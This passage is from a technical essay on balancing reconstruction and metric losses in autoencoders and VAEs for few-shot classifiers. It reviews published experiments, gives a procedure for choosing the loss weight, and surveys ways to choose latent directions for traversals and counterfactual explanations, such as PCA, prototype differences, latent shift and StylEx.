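With two latent dimensions, the encoder can output $(u,c)$. The reconstruction error is then 0, and a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using only $c$. A classifier that compares distances does worse because $u$ dominates them. The squared distance between two inputs of the same class averages 200, and a difference in class adds only 4. If $u$ follows a normal distribution, nearest-prototype classification with one support example per class would be right only about 52% of the time. More support examples would help, because averaging moves both prototypes towards $u=0$.

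The encoder can solve the problem by shrinking the nuisance coordinate $u$. Dividing $u$ by 10 raises one-shot accuracy to about 91%, and dividing it by 100 raises it to almost 100%. In a plain autoencoder, the decoder can undo the scaling by multiplying by 100, so the reconstruction error stays at 0. Both losses are then close to their minimum, and the exact value of $\lambda$ matters much less. But the decoder also multiplies any error in the shrunken coordinate by 100, which may matter when it receives an averaged prototype instead of a real image's embedding.

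This solution has a higher loss in a VAE, because a decoder that multiplies the nuisance by 100 also multiplies the VAE's noise by 100. To keep the resulting error small, the encoder has to reduce the noise, which raises the KL penalty. The table shows the KL penalty for the nuisance coordinate when the noise is allowed to add a squared error of 0.5.

| Encoder divides $u$ by | Spread of $u$ in the embedding | Noise $\sigma$ | KL penalty |
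|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 2.65 nats |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 4.46 nats |

The KL penalty is lowest at a spread of about 1, so the VAE shrinks the nuisance tenfold even without the metric loss. Shrinking it another tenfold adds about $1.8\beta$ to the loss, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Training will shrink it that far only if doing so lowers the classification loss by more than $1.8\beta$.

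The weight $\beta$ also affects which coordinates the VAE keeps. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki, 2020) shows that a trained VAE tolerates noise with a variance of about $\beta/2$ in each coordinate it uses, measured on the scale of the input. In the linear example without a metric loss, and with $\lambda=1$, the VAE drops any coordinate whose variance is $\beta/2$ or less. It therefore drops the class at $\beta=2$ and the nuisance at $\beta=200$. Between these values, a VAE with two latent dimensions uses only one, which encodes the nuisance.

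When $\lambda$ multiplies the reconstruction error, the limit becomes $\beta/(2\lambda)$, so raising $\lambda$ reduces the noise as well as strengthening reconstruction. Tuning $\lambda$ first and $\beta$ afterwards therefore makes little sense, as does carrying either value over to a model with a different latent size. The weights determine which information is kept in a small embedding, but in a large one they mainly affect how much each piece of information contributes to the distances.

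### How far real images resemble the example

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, analysed the same kind of joint loss for linear networks. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the best solution becomes ordinary least-squares prediction of the labels, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it becomes PCA. The solution is the same for every $\lambda$ only if the directions that matter most for the images are also those that matter most for the labels. They say this never holds exactly in practice.

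They therefore measured partial agreement on seven datasets by testing how well the best reconstruction features of each latent size could predict the labels. For images without backgrounds, the two tasks agreed well even when the latent size was only 20% of the input size. Agreement was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but fewer classes. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, agreement grew only in proportion to the latent size, and full agreement required as many latent dimensions as input dimensions.

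They then tested this with a non-linear classifier. They used PCA to remove either the low-variance or the high-variance pixel directions from TinyImageNet images, then trained a small network on the filtered images. Keeping the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, gave 45% accuracy. Keeping the bottom directions, which explain only 20%, gave 55%. The two sets overlap, since the percentages of variance add up to more than 100. The word "uninformative" in the paper's title is too strong, because even 45% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. But the comparison shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to what a classifier can use. The exceptions were again datasets without backgrounds.

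Balestriero and LeCun tracked an autoencoder's reconstructions during training and found that it learned the high-variance directions first, while the low-variance ones improved exponentially more slowly. Someone who stops training when the reconstructions look good may therefore stop before the embedding contains the low-variance details that separate the classes.

Another experiment in the paper is more encouraging for joint training. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. The models in each pair differed only in that one also had a linear classifier on its embedding, trained with the labels. Accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90% for the same reconstruction error. Adding the classification loss did not change the reconstruction error on training or test images. They attribute this to a large embedding having room for both the high-variance directions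 and the informative ones, as in the example with two latent dimensions.

However, they measured accuracy with classifiers trained on the embeddings, and such a classifier can learn to ignore nuisance directions. In the example above, the embedding $(u,c)$ would score 100% on such a test but 52% on a one-shot test that uses distances. A high score from a trained classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that distances in the space are useful.

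Changing the reconstruction task can also reduce the conflict, for example by hiding parts of the image from the encoder, as MAE does. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, masking increased the agreement with classification on CIFAR-100. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where agreement was already high, every mask larger than a single pixel reduced it. They also prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input pixels makes no difference in the linear case. This result doesn't apply to a VAE's noise, which is added to the embedding instead.

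*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for training without labels. It compares reconstruction with joint-embedding methods, which match the embeddings of altered versions of the same input. Reconstruction is preferable when irrelevant features are weak and little is known about which alterations would help, but joint embedding is better when those features are strong, as image backgrounds often are.

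Pixel error can also fail to measure a difference that matters, such as how far an object has moved. *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features* (Michlo, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) shows this with images of a square of 8 × 8 pixels that moves across a grid 8 pixels at a time. Moving the square to any other cell changes 64 pixels where it was and 64 where it is now, so the pixel error between two images is the same whether the square has moved one cell or crossed the whole grid. VAEs learned position much better when the steps were smaller, so that successive squares overlapped.

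To fix this, they added a triplet loss with its own weight. They took the triplets from an agent's recorded path through the grid, assuming that images close together in time show similar positions. Distances between the learned features matched the true distances better than in VAEs without the triplet loss. A second agent that received the frozen features also learned to reach a target corner more successfully. Reconstruction alone could not have produced the right distances here at any weight, because it lacked information about how positions relate to one another.

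### Adding a triplet loss to a VAE

Ishfaq, Hoogi and Rubin (2018), in *TVAE*, trained a VAE and a triplet loss together on MNIST. The triplet loss uses only the means $\mu$ from the encoder, without the noise:

$$L=L_{rec}+D_{KL}+\max\left(0,\ \lVert\mu_a-\mu_p\rVert-\lVert\mu_a-\mu_n\rVert+m\right)$$

The subscripts stand for anchor, positive and negative, and $m$ is the margin. All three terms have a weight of 1. With 20 latent dimensions, the model satisfied the margin in 95.60% of test triplets, compared with 75.08% for a VAE trained without the triplet loss.

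The metric loss clearly changed the space, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret because the test measures exactly what the triplet loss trains. A triplet also fails the test if the negative is farther away than the positive but by less than the margin, so the plain VAE must have put at least 75% of the triplets in the right order, and possibly many more. MNIST digits also have no background, and reconstruction and classification agree best on such images.

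Ishfaq and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye and found them as good as the plain VAE's. They report neither reconstruction errors nor results for an encoder trained with the triplet loss alone. The experiment therefore shows what a triplet loss adds to a VAE, but not how much adding a decoder reduces accuracy, which someone who wants to inspect a metric-learning encoder needs to know.

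### Adding a decoder to a triplet network

Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) include that comparison in their study of road layouts, *Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space*. They wanted to find roads on which nobody had yet tested a self-driving car. They drew about 70,000 map sections as small overhead images, with grey roads on a black background, and built a graph of how the lanes connect in each section. They counted two images as similar if their graphs had the same structure.

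The triplet loss used this similarity, and a decoder reconstructed the anchor image from its 50-dimensional embedding. The two losses had equal weights. Wurst and colleagues added the decoder to improve the embedding, not to produce pictures for people. Two roundabouts can have the same connections but different shapes, and the reconstruction loss favors embeddings that also record the shape.

With the decoder, the average pixel distance between an image and its five nearest neighbours in the embedding space fell from 25.61 to 16.90. Reconstruction directly rewards this kind of similarity, so some improvement was to be expected. More surprisingly, adding the triplet loss to training on reconstruction alone also lowered the distance, from 18.28 to 17.07 with a larger encoder.

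The effect on finding unfamiliar roads was less clear. The researchers treated motorways as known and checked whether standard outlier detectors could pick out rural and city roads from their embeddings. The table compares the same small encoder with and without the decoder, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing.

| Outlier detector | Triplet loss only | Triplet loss and decoder |
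|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detection | 0.892 | 0.954 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.913 | 0.954 |
| Isolation forest | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| UMAP-based entropy score | 0.775 | 0.696 |

Wurst and colleagues base their summary on angle-based detection, where the decoder brought the largest gain. But the best result came from the encoder without a decoder, and the averages of the two columns are almost equal, at 0.895 and 0.897. They acknowledge that the decoder's contribution to detection is less clear than the triplet loss's, which raised angle-based detection from 0.784 to 0.956 in the larger encoder. Reconstruction made neighbours look more alike and did not consistently harm detection. This is a favourable case, since the images contain little besides the roads and the researchers considered shape relevant to the task.

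The two losses can also be applied one after the other. In *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation with Variational Autoencoders and Deep Metric Learning*, Grosnit, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) first trained a VAE on unlabelled data, then continued with a metric loss on a small number of labelled examples. They wanted to search the latent space for inputs with a high score, such as molecules with a desired property. On one molecule benchmark, they report the best results to date with 3% of the labelled data that earlier methods had used. They replaced the triplet loss's sharp cutoff with a smooth curve because the usual form made training unstable. Training in this order suits projects with many images and few labels, but the metric loss still changes the encoder, so the decoder has to keep training alongside it.

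### Frozen features and three kinds of suitability

Representation autoencoders, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, avoid the choice of $\lambda$ because the encoder stays frozen, so reconstruction can't reduce its accuracy. The size of the embedding largely explains how they can reconstruct images well even if, as claimed, recognition and reconstruction need different features. For a 256 × 256 colour image, the standard version of DINOv2 outputs 256 vectors of 768 numbers, or 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as the image contains. SD-VAE keeps 4,096, so the frozen encoders have far more room for visual detail that recognition doesn't need.

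In this comparison, MAE reconstructed best but DINOv2 classified best, and Zheng and colleagues found that DINOv2 was also the best basis for generating new images. Low reconstruction error therefore predicted neither classification accuracy nor generation quality.

An embedding's suitability for generation depends partly on the generator. Zheng and colleagues measured it with FID, the counterpart of rFID for generated images. A standard diffusion model trained on DINOv2's embeddings scored 23.08, much worse than the 7.13 it reached with SD-VAE. They traced the problem partly to the network's width, which has to be at least 768, the number of values in each vector. They also changed the noise schedule used in training and trained the decoder on slightly noisy embeddings, because generated vectors are never exactly like real ones. The final system used the same encoder and reached 1.51, or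 1.13 with guidance, which steers generation towards more typical images. The poor first score was therefore not evidence against the encoder's embedding.

Singh and colleagues report that their later version, which sums several encoder layers, needed a tenth of the training for generation. Good generation doesn't require a latent space that can be decoded. *PixelDiT2* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generates pixels directly, using a frozen encoder as a guide and no decoder, and reaches an FID of 1.46. The paper lists 1.13 for the representation autoencoder on the same task.

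Pictures are useful for inspection only if people can learn something true about the encoder from them, and none of these scores measures that. Accurate backgrounds lower reconstruction error. The error can even mislead, since in one experiment people did worst with the model that had the lowest reconstruction error. The weight on reconstruction should therefore depend first on accuracy and reconstruction error, and then on a test with people wherever the pictures are meant to inform them.

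### A procedure for choosing the weight

AutoProtoNet, TVAE and the road-layout model all used a weight of 1, and their papers report no other value. The following procedure is therefore based on the arithmetic above and ordinary practice in tuning networks, not on a study that compared ways of choosing $\lambda$.

1. Fix the latent size, the decoder and the definition of the reconstruction error, including whether the program adds or averages over pixels.
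2. Train a reference model in which the reconstruction gradient stops before the encoder. Its accuracy is the target, and its reconstruction error shows how much the decoder can draw when the encoder ignores reconstruction.
3. Train a second reference model on reconstruction alone. Its error is roughly the lowest this pair of networks can reach.
4. Train joint models with $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 100 in steps of a factor of ten. Use at least five random seeds for each value, and train all the models for equally long.
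5. Plot accuracy against reconstruction error on validation data, with one point per run. For few-shot models, the validation data should consist of classes that are absent from training, and accuracy should come from the distance rule that the finished system will use.
6. Decide how much accuracy the project can give up, for example half a percentage point. Among the weights that stay within this limit, choose the one with the lowest reconstruction error. If several are equally good within the variation between seeds, choose the smallest, because it changes the encoder least.
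7. Try a few more values around the chosen one, and then measure the final model once on test data.

The total loss can't replace the plot in step 5 because it depends on $\lambda$. A model with a small weight can have a lower total even if it is worse at both tasks. It is best to set the limit in step 6 before anyone sees the reconstructions, since attractive ones make it easy to excuse a drop in accuracy.

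The plot can also help show whether the embedding is large enough. If accuracy stays level while the error falls, the embedding has room for both tasks. If accuracy drops suddenly between two neighbouring weights, as in the example with one latent dimension, the embedding is probably too small, and a larger one may help more than a finer search over weights. However, Long, Cartis and Fink Shustin (2025), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization*, found that extra latent dimensions extend what a VAE's decoder can produce but make the space harder to search. They may also make it harder to explore by hand, because there are more directions to look at.

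A larger decoder is also worth trying before a higher $\lambda$. Zheng and colleagues lowered the reconstruction score from 0.58 to 0.49 by using a larger decoder with the same frozen encoder. This doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas raising $\lambda$ may. For a VAE, the sweep should also cover a few values of $\beta$, because the amount of noise depends on the ratio of the two weights.

Some signs of a bad weight are visible without the full sweep.

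| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is below the reference model's with most seeds | $\lambda$ too high | Lower $\lambda$ tenfold and compare |
| Nearest neighbours share a background or pose but not a class | $\lambda$ too high, or an embedding that is too small | Compare the neighbours with the reference model's |
| All images of a class decode to almost the same picture | $\lambda$ too low | Compare the error with that of always drawing the class average |
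| Pictures hardly change between two prototypes | $\lambda$ too low, or a weak decoder | Train a larger decoder on the frozen encoder |
| Most VAE coordinates contain only noise | $\beta$ too high relative to $\lambda$ | Calculate the KL penalty for each coordinate |

In a VAE, the coordinates that carry no information are easy to find because their KL penalty is 0. Nakagawa and colleagues rank the remaining coordinates by the average of $1/\sigma_j^2$ over the dataset, which estimates how much each one affects the picture. In a test with three known factors whose variances had the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, this measure gave 1 : 4.4 : 17.7. In a VAE trained on celebrity faces, only the first 26 coordinates had a real effect. The top-ranked ones changed the brightness of the background, the direction of the face and the colour of the hair, while coordinates around the sixteenth changed the facial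 expression. For a classifier of smiles, a coordinate in the middle of this ranking could matter more than the one at the top.

With a metric loss, a coordinate can also carry information that the classifier uses and the decoder ignores. The KL penalty doesn't reveal this, because it is well above 0 for such a coordinate even though moving along it leaves the decoded image unchanged. Shifting each coordinate by its usual spread, and recording the change in both the decoded image and the distances to the prototypes, can identify these coordinates. Repeating the test along the lines between prototypes also helps. If a shift changes the predicted class but not the image, viewers can't see the reason for that decision, however low the reconstruction error is.

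## Finding directions and rendering them as images

In a traversal, the decoder $g$ produces images $g(z+td)$ from a starting embedding $z$, a direction $d$ and a few step sizes $t$. Choosing $d$ is the hard part because a 1,600-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, and most of them have no effect on any given decision.

### Directions that affect a nearest-prototype decision

For a nearest-prototype classifier with squared Euclidean distance, the directions that matter follow from the prototypes. Expanding the distance from a query $z$ to the prototype $c_k$ gives

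$$\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-2c_k^{T}z+\lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

As Snell and colleagues point out, the term $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare class A with class B:

$$\lVert z-c_B\rVert^2-\lVert z-c_A\rVert^2=2(c_A-c_B)^{T}z+\lVert c_B\rVert^2-\lVert c_A\rVert^2$$

This difference is linear in $z$, and under the softmax rule it equals the log-odds of A over B. It depends only on the query's position along the line joining the two prototypes. In the earlier example, with prototypes (1, 1) and (3, 2) and a query at (1.5, 2), the difference is −10 + 13 − 2 = 1, which corresponds to the 73% probability of A.

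A 5-way decision depends on at most four directions in the embedding space. Subtracting one class's prototype from each of the other four gives four vectors, and every difference between two prototypes is a combination of them. Moving a query at right angles to all four vectors changes its squared distances to the five prototypes by the same amount, so the class probabilities stay the same. AutoProtoNet embeds miniImageNet photographs in 1,600 dimensions, so at least 1,596 independent directions have no effect on the decision.

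The prototypes can also change without affecting how queries are classified. If we add one vector, at right angles to those four, to all five prototypes, no query changes class, but every decoded prototype might get a darker background. A decoded prototype therefore mostly shows features that do not affect the decision.

Only four of the 1,600 directions are relevant to the task, but they may account for far more of the visible differences than their number suggests, because training pushes classes apart. A task with other classes will depend on other directions.

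To see what separates A from B, we can move the query along $c_B-c_A$ and decode the results. It reaches the boundary at

$$t_0=\frac{\lVert z-c_B\rVert^2-\lVert z-c_A\rVert^2}{2\lVert c_B-c_A\rVert^2}$$

In the example, $t_0$ is 0.1 and the query moves to (1.7, 2.1), the same point that GdVAE's formula gave. Moving the query straight to prototype B would also change its class, but would replace the query's background and pose with the prototype's.

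The derivation doesn't cover face verification, which compares a single distance with a threshold. Moving straight away from the stored embedding in any direction raises that distance, so no small set of directions is enough.

### Single latent axes

The simplest direction is a coordinate axis, along which only $z_j$ changes. The images are easy to interpret if each coordinate controls one property, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images alone can't guarantee this. For any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every coordinate with every other but leave the distribution unchanged. For a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, a 45-degree rotation does this. The decoder can undo the rotation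 and produce the same images, so the images can't show which axes are meaningful.

A particular model might still find good axes because of its design or its data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify a well-disentangled model without labels. Someone who trains ten VAEs and keeps the one with the neatest traversals is in effect using their own visual judgment as labels.

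Training an encoder on several supervised tasks can make its individual coordinates easier to interpret. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) trained some encoders on ten artificial prediction tasks together and others on just one of them. They then froze the encoders, fitted decoders with the same architecture, and varied one coordinate at a time from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For an encoder trained on all ten tasks, one coordinate controlled the position of a simple shape and another its size. For a single-task encoder, even a small change in any coordinate degraded the picture.

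The single-task encoder's reconstructions were blurry before any change, so it had probably discarded much of the image. The fixed range could also have put it at a disadvantage, since a step of 1 may be small for one encoder and far outside the data for another.

Few-shot training also involves many tasks, but a nearest-prototype rule gives the axes no special role, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every distance unchanged. An axis is therefore a poor first choice of direction to render unless another part of the model distinguishes it from other directions.

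### Principal components

With $m$ for the mean of $n$ embeddings, PCA computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i(z_i-m)(z_i-m)^{T}$$

and solves $\Sigma u_k=\lambda_ku_k$. The eigenvector $u_1$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. This requires no labels, and decoding $m+tu_1$ gives a quick impression of what dominates the space.

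In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis to find controls for GANs. StyleGAN first converts random noise into a learned intermediate vector, and they computed the principal components of many such vectors. BigGAN lacks this intermediate space. They instead computed the components from the activations of one of its layers, then used linear regression to find matching directions in the input (*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey). In the notation of *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021), an edited image is $G(z+Ws)$, where $G$ is the generator, $z$ is the original vector, the columns of $W$ are the directions, and $s$ sets how far to move along each.

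This indirect approach is necessary because standard normal noise varies equally in all directions, so no direction stands out as a principal component. A VAE can have the same problem if its KL penalty makes the embeddings nearly standard normal.

Härkönen and colleagues obtained controls for viewpoint, ageing, lighting and time of day by applying a change to only some of the generator's layers. However, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that such directions can change several properties at once, even when the images are high quality. They separated properties better with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. PCA's components are only uncorrelated, and they have to be at right angles to one another, although the directions of real properties need not be.

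The larger problem for inspecting a classifier is that the directions in which embeddings vary most may not be the ones that affect its decisions. In the earlier example with a nuisance of variance 100, the first component would be the nuisance. A quick test is to compute the cosine between $u_k$ and $c_A-c_B$. If it is near 0, the component hardly affects the choice between A and B, however striking its images are. Running PCA on a task's five prototypes instead of all the embeddings gives at most four components, which together span every direction the decision uses.

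### Differences between class means

The Embedding Projector's axis between the centres of two labelled groups can also serve as a direction. For images with and without an attribute, it is

$$d=\bar z_{\text{with}}-\bar z_{\text{without}}$$

*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes a smile vector computed this way from CelebA. The attribute is nearly balanced, with about 48% of the people in the photographs smiling, but smiling is correlated with gender in the data, so an early version of the vector also changed gender.

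Suppose smiling and gender each add a fixed vector to the embedding, and women make up 70% of the smiling faces and 50% of the others. The difference between the two groups' mean embeddings is then the smile vector plus a fifth of the gender vector. The paper removed the gender part from its smile vector by repeating images until both groups contained the same share of women. It used similar balancing to separate smiling from having an open mouth.

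A difference between means shows how two groups differ in the data, which need not be what the classifier uses. The two coincide when the classifier itself compares distances to class means. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, studied such a case. Their encoder is an invertible network, so its exact inverse serves as the decoder, and it assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean. To change an image from class $p$ to class $q$, they average the embeddings of the training images that the model assigns to each class, call the difference $\Delta$, and compute

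$$\hat x=f^{-1}\big(f(x)+\alpha\Delta\big)$$

Hvilshøj and colleagues produce two counterfactual images for each input. One uses the value $\alpha_0$ that puts the embedding on the boundary, which a formula gives without any search. The other uses $\alpha_1=0.8+\alpha_0/2$ and should show the new class clearly. For an image at the centre of its class, $\alpha_0$ is about 0.5 and $\alpha_1$ about 1.05, so the embedding lands near the centre of the other class. This rule is rough, and it fails if $\alpha_0$ exceeds 1.6, because $\alpha_1$ is then smaller than $\alpha_0$ and the embedding doesn't reach the boundary. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee a change of class, but they observed one in practice.

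A test of the method used handwritten digits with random labels, each label marked by a white pixel in the left-hand column. The counterfactuals correctly moved this pixel and left the digit unchanged. At the boundary, the pixel almost disappeared.

On photographs of faces, the method produced smiles without visibly changing the hair or background, but mouths that had to open or close often looked unrealistic with the larger step. For a lipstick classifier, the changes covered the whole face and were nearly identical to those for heavy makeup. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to detect makeup in general, which is reasonable because this classifier compares distances to means. With another kind of classifier, the same pictures might show only that people who wear lipstick tend to wear other makeup too.

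### The weights of a linear classifier

Many encoders feed a linear classifier, which computes a score called a logit, $w^{T}z+b$, and predicts the positive class when it is above 0. Moving the embedding by $\alpha w$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta=\alpha\,w^{T}w$$

If $w=(3,4)$, then $w^{T}w = 9 + 16 = 25$, so moving an embedding by $\alpha w$ changes its logit by $25\alpha$. An image with a logit of 2, or a probability of 88%, reaches the boundary at a logit of 0 when $\alpha=-0.08$. Its embedding has then moved by (−0.24, −0.32), a distance of 0.4, which is the shortest step that reaches the boundary. Changing only the first coordinate would take a step of about 0.67, and moving along (4, −3) would not change the logit at all.

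Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used this step in an invertible network that distinguishes two kinds of abstract animal. The network's exact inverse turns each new vector into an image, so no separately trained decoder introduces errors. Even so, the images helped people about as much overall as a simple grid of example images.

A classifier's weight vector can point in a different direction from the difference between class means. Suppose the first coordinate contains the class, +1 or −1, plus the brightness of the photograph, and the second contains only the brightness. The classifier can recover the class perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so $w=(1,-1)$. The difference between the class means is $(2,0)$, since brightness is the same on average in both classes. A traversal along $w$ therefore changes the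 brightness coordinate, although brightness alone does not predict the class. The resulting pictures show the shortest way to change the classifier's output. To see how the classes typically differ, one can traverse the mean difference instead.

A direction can also depend on the starting image. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict a new latent vector from the original one and the desired attributes. Other attributes often changed along with the intended one. The researchers see this as a strength, because attributes are correlated in real faces and the results may look more realistic. But it makes a classifier harder to inspect, since the viewer can't tell which changes affected the score.

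### The gradient through the decoder

Sometimes the classifier takes images as input and has no connection to the autoencoder's latent space. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, connect the two through the decoder. With $C$ for the classifier's output, they compute

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial C(g(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x_\lambda=g(z_\lambda)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small step raises the prediction fastest. A positive $\lambda$ should exaggerate the features that the classifier responds to, and a negative one should remove them. The method, called latent shift, works with any differentiable classifier, and the autoencoder can be trained independently of the classifier.

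Applying a gradient directly to the pixels would usually produce an adversarial example, an image with changes too small to see that still alter the prediction. Moving in latent space limits the changes to what the decoder can draw. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial C(g(z))}{\partial z}=J^{T}\nabla_xC$$

where $J$ again contains the decoder's derivatives, so the gradient favours latent directions that the decoder amplifies. The result therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier.

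Cohen and colleagues saw this dependence when they varied the size of the autoencoder's embedding while studying chest X-ray classifiers, including one that detects an enlarged heart. With a large embedding, the changes were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease. With a smaller one, the size of the heart changed smoothly, but if the embedding was too small, the ribs disappeared. They settled on an embedding of 4,608 numbers.

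Comparing several classifiers is fairer when they all use the same autoencoder. For an enlarged heart, following one classifier's gradient changed mostly one side of the heart in the image, while following another's changed both sides.

Latent shift uses the gradient only at the starting point, so it can go wrong if the prediction doesn't change smoothly. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, examined this on MNIST digits by decoding points on a straight line between two embeddings and recording an image classifier's output probability. It stayed near 0 or 1 for long stretches and jumped in between, sometimes with several local peaks. On a flat stretch the gradient is close to zero and gives little guidance.

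An earlier method, REVISE, recalculates the gradient after every step. It searches for a $z'$ that minimises

$$L\big(C(g(z')),y'\big)+\lambda\,d\big(x,g(z')\big)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss for the desired class $y'$ and $d$ measures the distance from the original image. In Theobald and colleagues' tests, it turned a 5 into a meaningless symbol that the classifier labelled 1 with at least 99% probability. They got smoother probabilities by training the classifier directly on the VAE's embeddings, and combined 50 such classifiers to make the gradient more stable. However, this explains only the new classifier. As they acknowledge, it can't be used to inspect an existing one.

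### Searching the style coordinates of a GAN

Following a gradient usually changes many properties at once. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, which searches for individual coordinates that each change one property. It uses StyleGAN2, whose generator takes a set of style coordinates at every layer. Earlier work had found that individual style coordinates often control one visible property.

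An ordinary GAN may never learn to draw the details that a particular classifier depends on. StylEx therefore trains an encoder and a generator with the classifier's help. The generator receives the encoder's vector together with the classifier's output for the original image $x$, and produces a reconstruction $x'$. The loss is

$$L=L_{adv}+L_{reg}+L_{rec}+D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\big)$$

$L_{adv}$ is the usual GAN loss, and $L_{reg}$ regularises the generator. $L_{rec}$ compares the reconstruction with the original in pixels, in the features of another network and in the encoder's embedding. The last term penalises reconstructions classified differently from the original.

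After training, a procedure called AttFind selects coordinates for a class $y$:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to $y$.
2. Shift each style coordinate up and down in every image, and record the change in the logit for $y$.
3. Average the changes over the images, and discard any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
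5. Remove the images in which this change was large enough, and repeat with the rest.

To explain a single image's classification, a user can list the coordinates that individually affect it most, or change coordinates cumulatively, one at a time, until it flips. The second method helps when no single property is decisive. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the classification from sick to healthy.

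The researchers took 1,000 images for each classifier and measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classification. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
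| Sick and healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was decisive for retinal images, where the generator trained without it produced only healthy eyes. Any decoder trained only to produce accurate or realistic pixels could have the same problem, because a small sign of disease contributes little to either goal. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision for only a quarter of the images, while changing 40 flipped it for 94%.

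These percentages measure the classifier's response to generated images, and the generator was trained to produce the right response. They don't show that people can see the changes, although participants in a user study could usually recognise them. StylEx also requires training a large GAN for each classifier, whereas latent shift can reuse one autoencoder.

### Choosing the steps

A step of 1 has no fixed meaning, because embedding spaces differ in scale. It is better to measure steps in units of the data's spread. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the standard deviation of the embeddings along it is

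$$s_d=\sqrt{d^{T}\Sigma d}$$

and a series might show $-2s_d$, $-s_d$, 0, $s_d$ and $2s_d$. In the example with $w=(3,4)$, the boundary is 0.4 away. If $s_d$ is 2, this is a small and ordinary change. If $s_d$ is 0.1, the boundary is four standard deviations away, and the decoder may never have seen anything like the result. When $d$ separates two classes, the spread within one class is the better unit, because the overall spread includes the gap between them.

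Another option is to choose steps by their effect on the classifier. Cohen and colleagues search for the values of $\lambda$ at which the prediction has fallen by 30% and risen by 5%. The suitable range of $\lambda$ varied widely between decoders. They found the disease easiest to see in image series that removed it, whereas earlier work had exaggerated it.

Even a moderate step along one direction can leave the region that contains data. A simple safeguard is to measure each point's distance to the nearest training embedding, and to omit or mark points where this is much larger than the usual distance between neighbouring training embeddings.

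### Straight lines and curved paths

Straight lines cause a particular problem in high-dimensional normal distributions. A random vector with 100 independent standard normal coordinates has a length of about 10, and the length rarely differs from this by more than 2. The midpoint between two such vectors has a length of only about 7, so it is a very unlikely point even though both ends are typical. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) therefore follows White's suggestion to use spherical interpolation,

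$$z(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,z_2$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two vectors. If they have the same length, every point on the path has that length too. This also suits encoders like FaceNet, which put every embedding on a sphere.

But a nearest-prototype classifier chooses between two prototypes based on a point's position along the straight line between them. If the prototypes have equal length, the curved path's detour doesn't affect that choice, so any change it causes in the images is a distraction. A straight line is therefore better for explaining a decision, provided the decoder can handle the points on it, while a curved path is better for exploring the space generally.

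Some changes don't correspond to one shared direction. Swapping red and blue in SigLIP's features, for example, required a reflection, which moves each embedding by a different amount and often in a different direction.

### Strips, grids and animations

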